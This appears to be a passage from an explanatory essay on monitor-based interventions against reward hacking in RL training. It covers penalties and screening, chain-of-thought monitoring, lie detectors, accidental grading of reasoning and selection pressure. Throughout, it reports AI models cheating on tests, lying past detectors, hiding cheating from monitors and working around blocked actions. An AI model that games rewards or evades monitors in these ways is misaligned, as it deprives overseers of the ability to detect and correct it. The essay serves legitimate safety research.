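Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a coding task with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The standard penalty is 3. With one correct answer, two wrong ones and one flagged cheat that passes the tests, the advantages are:

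| Answer | Reward | Logging | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Wrong (each of two) | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Flagged cheat | 3.5 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |

If a detected cheat is only logged, training reinforces it as strongly as a correct answer. Penalising the cheat makes it equivalent to a wrong answer, while screening it out means training neither reinforces nor discourages it directly.

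Suppose the group has two wrong answers and two cheats, and the monitor misses one cheat. With logging, both cheats have an advantage of 1. The missed cheat's advantage rises to 1.73 with a penalty and to 1.41 with screening. Both interventions therefore reinforce missed cheating more strongly than logging does.

### A penalty on flagged reasoning

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues monitored a reasoning model while it learned to repair code until all the unit tests passed. The monitor, another language model (GPT-4o) with a simple prompt, caught far more cheating when it could read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions. During one run, the reasoning model found two cheats that worked in nearly every task. The team fixed the bugs that allowed them, and the cheating rate fell sharply.

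In a separate experiment, the researchers lowered the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

The monitor in this experiment read only the agent's reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study that kind of supervision in isolation. Cheating therefore still earned the full reward if the monitor did not flag the reasoning. A monitor that also read the agent's actions might have caught much of the remaining cheating, so the result does not show that every penalty fails in this way.

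OpenAI reports that light pressure on the chain of thought can make models more capable and better aligned. But it advises extreme caution because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

### A coding task with a known loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard programming problems, without a chain of thought. A loophole let the model replace the function that tested its code. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the model's own test but failed the real ones. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers.

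The team published a preliminary benchmark in December 2025, with three runs of 200 training steps for each setting. Without intervention, the trained models cheated on about 79% of problems, and on another 14% they gave a correct answer but replaced the test anyway. The team tried a perfect monitor, two simulated monitors that made random mistakes, a probe that read the model's internal activity, and a language model acting as judge.

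| Monitor | Cheating with a penalty | Cheating with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Near 0% | 0.9% |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 15% on average, from one bad run | More than with a penalty |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | No run above 20% | More than with a penalty |
| Probe, about 80% accurate in training | 0% | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Judge, about 50% accurate in training | Largely suppressed | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

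With the perfect monitor, both interventions produced models that coded slightly better than models trained on the same problems without the loophole. Less accurate monitors reduced coding skill because they also penalised or discarded honest work, and the judge reduced it the most. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with a penalty.

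A single run accounts for the probe's apparent advantage over a more accurate simulated monitor. A follow-up workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a medical task and also reported encouraging results. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without loopholes, with no significant increase in cheating.

The conference version's results are less encouraging. Across ten runs of 400 steps for each setting, most runs penalised by a probe or a judge ended with more cheating than correct answers. Models trained against the judge finished only slightly better at coding than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe slightly worse.

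The monitors differed between the two versions, as did the number of runs. In the preliminary benchmark, the probe was trained on examples of this loophole, and the judge's instructions described similar cheats. The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of cheating. In the conference version, the main probe was trained on other kinds of deception, and the judge received only a general description of reward hacking. Before the agent's training, this probe caught 51% of cheats and the judge caught 67%. When Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on examples of the loophole, it again suppressed the cheating. A developer who already has such examples could often fix the loophole instead.

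### When cheating still pays

Some of these failures need no change in the monitor's accuracy. Suppose the monitor flags a share t of cheats and a share f of honest answers, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. With a penalty of w, a successful cheat earns 3.5 − tw on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − fw. Cheating therefore earns more whenever

$$s<1-\frac{w\,(t-f)}{3}$$

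With w = 3, the thresholds are:

| Monitor | Cheats flagged, t | Honest answers flagged, f | Cheating pays if honest success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | Never |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge in the conference version | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Probe in the conference version | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |

The model initially solved about 20% of its training problems, so cheating raised its expected reward on many of them from the start, even with the judge or the probe. Raising the penalty to 4 would remove the incentive to cheat under the simulated 90% monitor, but would also take more reward from honest answers each time the monitor wrongly flagged one.

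Under the formula, easier problems should also reduce cheating, because honest work then earns more reward. Wong and colleagues found that all of their unmonitored runs learned to cheat on the standard problems, but only 60% did on an easier set. Doubling the training length on the easier set barely changed that share, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

### Why screening let related behaviour grow

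In the conference version, four of ten runs learned to cheat even though a perfect monitor screened out every cheat. This happened because the paper does not count an answer as a cheat if it replaces the test but also solves the problem, so such answers stayed in the update and earned the full reward.

Consider a group of four answers.

| Answer | Replaces the test? | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
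|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 1 | 0.71 |
| Correct | Yes | 1 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | No | −1 | −1.41 |
| Cheat | Yes | −1 | 0 |

With a penalty, the two answers that replace the test have advantages of 1 and −1, which cancel out. With screening, only the answer with the positive advantage remains, so training reinforces replacing the test. The model then replaces the test more often, including on problems it can't solve, where doing so is cheating. This follows from the covariance rule, because replacing the test is positively correlated with reward within the screened group.

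Screening can also make an update depend on very few answers. In one run from the preliminary benchmark, an inaccurate monitor discarded more than half of the answers, and the cheats it missed made up most of what the model learned from. A screening monitor therefore has to flag related behaviour as well as completed cheats, without discarding too much honest work.

### Random and systematic mistakes

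Real monitors make systematic mistakes, so a model can learn which cheats they miss, which it can't do if the mistakes are random. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the judge in the conference version, although the judge was about 86% accurate before training and, by the formula above, gave less incentive to cheat.

A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work in training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were both about 85% accurate on a fixed set of answers, but models trained with a penalty from Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of test problems, while those trained with a penalty from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% in three runs that trained models against it. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so different judges can share weaknesses.

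In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic task described earlier, with a monitor designed to always flag one kind of cheating and never flag the others. After training with a penalty, the flagged kind had disappeared, so the monitor no longer detected any cheating, but another kind had risen from 1.6% of answers to about 26%. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

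Even a small model can learn to cheat in ways that a monitor misses. A model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned a small bonus for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged every word except "indeed". When flagged words were penalised, the model consistently used "indeed". It needed no information about the monitor, because "indeed" was the only one of the four words that still earned a bonus. Across six small tasks of this kind, screening also left high rates of unflagged cheating.

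Ward and colleagues propose another use for the flags, called gradient routing. They add two sets of parameters to a model. Flagged answers update only one set, which they remove after training, while unflagged answers update both. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding a flag. On *Countdown-Code*, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero after they removed that set, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. These experiments used simple rules as monitors, in settings chosen because penalties fail there, so they do not measure how often penalties fail in ordinary training.

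### Training against lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied lying in answers to questions about company information. They trained a detector on a model's internal activity and used it when labelling pairs of answers. Truthful answers were worth 1, undetected lies 2 and detected lies −1. They then trained a reward model on these labels.

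If every lie had the same chance t of detection, lying would earn 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, so telling the truth would earn more once the detector caught more than a third of lies. In practice, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. They had learned to favour lies that the detector missed, so the detector gave much less protection than its average detection rate suggested.

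| Training method | Lies caught by the detector at labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82% | 15% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model does not try new answers during training. This method kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model that cannot explore has more difficulty finding lies that a detector misses.

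When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty reduced lying towards zero. With a KL coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty reduced lying because it kept the trained model close to a reference model that was already largely honest. It would offer less protection if the reference model lied.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) tested deception detectors on a coding task in which models could hard-code the expected results. Models reliably stayed honest when the KL penalty and the detector penalty were both high enough. With weaker penalties, models could still deceive in ways the detector missed.

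### How strong the pressure should be

Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's influence early in training by dividing the average penalty by the average of the other rewards. Models cheated less in runs where the monitor had more influence, with a correlation of −0.65. Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating. The probe's scores also shifted more when it had more influence, but this correlation was weak, at −0.24. With a graded penalty of up to twice the reward for correctness, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty.

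A penalty can also suppress a behaviour while making the monitor worse at detecting it. In one run with a sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, but the probe's detection rate on cheats recorded from other runs fell from 89% before this training to 48% afterwards.

These findings seem to conflict with the good results *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports for high penalties. The KL penalty may explain part of the difference. Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, while Cundy and Gleave used 0.1 by default. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the rewards and training code differ, but a strong detector penalty probably has different effects when a weak KL penalty lets the model move far from its starting point. A strong KL penalty also reduces learning and, in some experiments, makes reasoning less faithful.

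Better design can reduce the behaviour considerably. In the medical task, a model earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive and the problems easier, and used either a stronger judge with a penalty or a probe with screening. Agreement with mistaken diagnoses fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole.

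In another task, models wrote biographies under a reward that gave too much weight to detail. The improved judge reduced the targeted behaviour, which was adding many false details, by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Penalising the worst biographies did not undo all the effects of the flawed reward. Even with the improved judge, only 32% of the models' claims were correct, compared with 49% for models trained on a balanced reward.

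### An experiment that could settle the question

The evidence suggests that penalties are more likely to remove a behaviour when the monitor catches nearly all instances of it, has access to the information needed to recognise it, and has no blind spot that training can exploit. The experiments don't yet show which of these conditions matters most, because they used different models, tasks, penalties and monitoring setups. OpenAI's monitor read only the model's reasoning, Wong and colleagues turned reasoning off, and Cundy and Gleave used the model's internal activity.

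A decisive experiment would train one reasoning model on tasks where researchers can identify every cheat. The monitor would read the reasoning, the actions or both. For each of these three inputs, the researchers would compare random with systematic mistakes at the same rates of missed cheats and false alarms. They would also test two values of the penalty and two of the KL coefficient, with at least ten random seeds per setting, for a total of at least 240 penalised runs. Screening would need at least another 120 runs. Logging alone would need at least 20, because its results do not depend on the monitor. Wong and colleagues carried out 670 runs for one paper, so the design is feasible for a small model.

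The researchers would track the true rate of cheating and the share of it that the monitor catches. If a monitor that read both reasoning and actions stayed accurate while cheating disappeared, the narrow view of OpenAI's monitor would explain much of its result. If accuracy fell anyway, the penalty would be the more likely cause. To test the Bayesian case for validation with the same runs, researchers could discard the logging runs that the monitor rejects and check whether the remaining models cheat less than the penalised ones.

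## Whether an unrewarded measurement stays reliable

Validation works only if training has not taught the model to pass the test. Developers can leave a measurement out of the reward and still optimise it indirectly. This can happen if their code has a bug, if a penalty on something else also affects the measurement, or if they use the measurement to choose between models.

### Graders that read the reasoning by mistake

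OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought, but in May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally shown them to some graders (here, language models that score transcripts) while training models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found the mistake by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

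OpenAI had two main reasons to think the damage was small. First, seeing the reasoning made no clear difference to the grader's scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. This score comes from tests in which a second model reads a chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

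Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

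Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In a test where a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded on 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error had some effect on such abilities, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable in general, which could explain the increase.

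Redwood Research describes two other cases at Anthropic. An error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning.

### Effects too small to detect

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects OpenAI's measurements could not detect.

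If the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, that would be 15 attempts in a million for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the review's figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication error). If the grader marked those attempts down, the model could learn to stop mentioning this wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not change. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such statements.

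The comparison of graders is also too coarse to exclude a weak influence. If two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree on 3% of attempts because their prompts differ, nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed the grades of another 1%. Redwood Research suggests that training might have used ten trillion tokens. In that case, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more reinforcement learning than most published studies of the subject have used.

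OpenAI also deliberately graded chains of thought in experiments. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than accidental grading had in any released model, and the measured properties of the reasoning did not change. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare admission might respond to training at a different speed.

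If the model learned to leave out such admissions, a monitor would probably still catch reasoning that led towards a damaging action. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. Later models could also learn to omit these admissions, because developers train them partly on text from earlier models.

### Penalties that spread from answers to reasoning

A penalty on a model's final answer can change its chain of thought even if every grader sees only the answer. One reason is that the same network writes both.

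Suppose a model has taken a shortcut. Let the log-odds that it mentions the shortcut be u + a in its answer and u + c in its reasoning, where u is the contribution of the weights that both share. Both log-odds start at 2, a probability of 88%. A penalty for mentioning the shortcut in the answer lowers u and a equally, and leaves c unchanged. When the answer's log-odds reach −4, or 2%, u has fallen by 3. The reasoning's log-odds are then −1, so the model mentions the shortcut in only 27% of its chains of thought.

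The other reason is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the answer mentions the shortcut 80% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time otherwise. If a mention in the answer lowers the reward by 1, reasoning that mentions the shortcut receives 0.7 less reward on average. Standard training gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalises that reasoning as if a grader had read it and subtracted 0.7. Developers could apply the penalty only to the answer's tokens, but it would still affect the reasoning through the shared weights.

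*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) reports this spillover in a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simple tasks. Penalising the model for mentioning something in its output also made it mention that thing less in its reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. In one case the model kept cheating but stopped saying so in either place. The tasks were narrow, and the cheating needed little or no reasoning. A model that needed written reasoning to work out a complicated cheat would have more incentive to keep the relevant thoughts there.

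Redwood Research guesses that spillover has affected the reasoning of Anthropic's models more than the accidental grading has. Those models do not strongly separate thinking from answering, and they sometimes reason in the answer, which graders are meant to see. The mismatches that remained when Golechha and colleagues applied the KL penalty only to output tokens may be another example of spillover.

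A model's reasoning can change even when neither the reasoning nor the outputs are rewarded. Early in training, Anthropic's models learn from transcripts of older models, which themselves learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. One model that Bakker and Anwar studied became harder to monitor after training on documents that described a monitor.

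### What an outer search can bring out

Developers usually try different settings, save checkpoints and compare logged numbers before deciding which version of a model to keep. This selection is a second round of optimisation, and it favours versions that score well on whichever numbers the developers compare.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used a small game to show that such a search can produce behaviour that the training inside it discourages. At each step, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so training optimised only the current reward and the agent should have learned to defect.

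If an agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

$$p-\tfrac12p-\tfrac12=\tfrac12(p-1)$$

The first term is the benefit from the previous step. Training treats that step as fixed, so it responds only to the penalty, −p/2, and lowers p. But if we compare whole agents by their rewards, those with a higher p score better.

The outer search in this experiment was population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes every agent's settings, such as the learning rate. Agents trained without this search almost always defected, while agents trained with it in large populations often cooperated. Cooperation was more common with more frequent selection and in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the search to copy.

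Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service that recommends articles. Each recommender learned to predict clicks, without being trained to influence its users. Selecting the most accurate of 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change sooner and more. Users whose interests have narrowed are easier to predict. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so tests on weaker systems would have missed it.

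As a remedy, the researchers moved agents between copies of the environment, so that a different agent received the benefits of cooperating. This brought cooperation in the game close to the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in small populations with selection at every step. The remedy did not work well for the recommenders.

Q-learning can also bring out a hidden incentive without an outer search. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, and it credited the reward from the earlier cooperation to its current choice.

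The delivery robot's owner could run into the same problem. Suppose the reward covers only speed, and the log records spills everywhere except in the service passage. Training alone still leads the robot to Fast. But if the owner trains 20 robots and repeatedly copies the ones with the fewest logged spills, this selection favours robots that use the passage, even though the reward formula still doesn't mention spills.

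### When validation becomes slow training

Rejecting models that fail a test does little to select for models that fool it, if developers then start again from scratch. Suppose 1% of candidate models hide a bad behaviour and always pass. The other 99% show it, but pass half the time by luck. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being one that hides the behaviour, however many candidates the developers try.

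If the developers test the whole group seven times during training and continue each time with copies of the models that passed, the odds in favour of hiding double each round. They rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 at the end, a 56% chance. Validation used this way acts as a slow form of training. Models that lack the behaviour would multiply just as fast as those that hide it, so the result depends on which kind was more common at the start.

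Developers also learn from failures, and the more a test reveals, the more they can adapt to it. Suppose a test uses newly drawn cases and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing any given bad model. The developers try up to five models and stop at the first pass. If they learn only that a model failed, their choice of the next one cannot depend on how it failed. The chance that a bad model passes is therefore at most 5 in 1,000.

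If each failure instead comes with one of nine scores, they can design the next model according to the score. They might then test any of

$$1+9+81+729+6{,}561=7{,}381$$

different models, depending on the scores they receive. Adding up the chances of error for all of these gives more than 1, so the 1 in 1,000 figure no longer guarantees anything. The true risk may still be small, but the developers cannot calculate it from the test's original error rate.

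Anthropic measured how much repeated feedback can help a model evade a monitor. It took examples of reward hacking that a key part of its training monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect.

| Attempts allowed | Feedback | Hacks that fell below the threshold for a severe issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| Up to 50, in ten rounds | The monitor's reasoning after each round | About 40% |

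Anthropic does not train against this monitor, so it considers the second condition unrealistically severe. The result still shows how much less reliable an evaluation can become when whoever is trying to pass it sees detailed results and can try again.

To limit this, Anthropic separates its measurements as machine-learning researchers separate training, validation and test data. Its monitors and audits are the test set, and developers do not train or repeatedly adjust models against them. When a monitor reveals a problem, developers recreate it in a small, fixed evaluation, which they use to test fixes. The data used to train the model to behave differently come from a third source.

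Some information still reaches training. During early use inside the company, Mythos Preview sometimes exceeded its permissions or took destructive shortcuts, and Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It designed the tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not adjust them in response to evaluation results. One such correction puts much less pressure on a measurement than 50 rounds of feedback. But if a developer uses the same monitors for many generations of models, and trains each generation partly on the previous one's outputs, the corrections can accumulate.

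### A decline without direct grading

A measurement can become less informative even when developers keep it out of the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought are substantially less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared among the longer ones. It remained in two tests where something in the prompt had influenced the model's answer but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that read only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, while those that read both the actions and the reasoning generally did worse.

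Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one set of tests, models must follow an instruction about their reasoning, such as alternating upper-case and lower-case letters, while they solve a problem. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability grew markedly during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models.

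OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the increase, which accompanied a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. One possible explanation is that when a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, its text reveals less, even if training puts no pressure on that text. Spillover from rewards on answers could produce a similar pattern, and the published results do not distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI did not find that Astra could hide reasoning essential to a task inside unrelated text, so monitors may still be able to read relevant reasoning when a task requires the model to write it out.

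OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This is a sensible safeguard, but if a future model falls close to the limit, developers will have to choose between versions partly by their monitorability scores, which will put those scores under selection pressure.

### Records and tests of independence

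The simplest way to check for accidental grading is to read a random sample of the exact inputs to the reward code. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 samples, though that may be too few to catch a rare error.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
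| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Reading 30,000 transcripts by hand is impractical, so Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test. A program changes only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than it does when recalculated without the edit, the chain of thought is affecting it. To look for the rare effects that worried OpenAI's reviewer, developers could insert the statements they most want to preserve, such as an admission of a misaligned goal, and check whether the reward falls.

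This test covers only what the grader reads directly. To detect spillover, developers would need to train the same model with and without the penalty on answers, then compare how often the reasoning reveals behaviour they can verify another way. A constant monitorability score would not rule out spillover, because it might not count the kind of statement that disappeared.

A useful record of selection would list every model or checkpoint that developers compared using the measurement, how detailed the results were, which versions they rejected and whether later versions started from the ones they kept. A company that reports a passing score after one attempt gives stronger evidence than one that reports the same score after 50, but readers can tell the difference only if the company publishes the number of attempts.

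Tests that did not exist during training offer further protection. OpenAI built two of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished, so nobody could have used them to choose between checkpoints. In one, an automatic reviewer blocks an action and the model should not try to get round the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of attempts and Astra in none. In the other, the model encounters a warning or an access restriction. The share of attempts in which the model looked for a way round it fell from 64% to 19%.

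A new test can still give a misleading result if the model recognises it as a test. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of attempts, versus 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says developers can treat an evaluation much like one the model saw in training when the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored.

Outsiders can check some of this if they have the same tests. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and released data and code for many of its tests. But public test questions can end up in later models' training data. Anthropic tries to prevent this by filtering out documents that contain canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that mark a file as test material. Developers would still need some private tests and a record of every time they used them.
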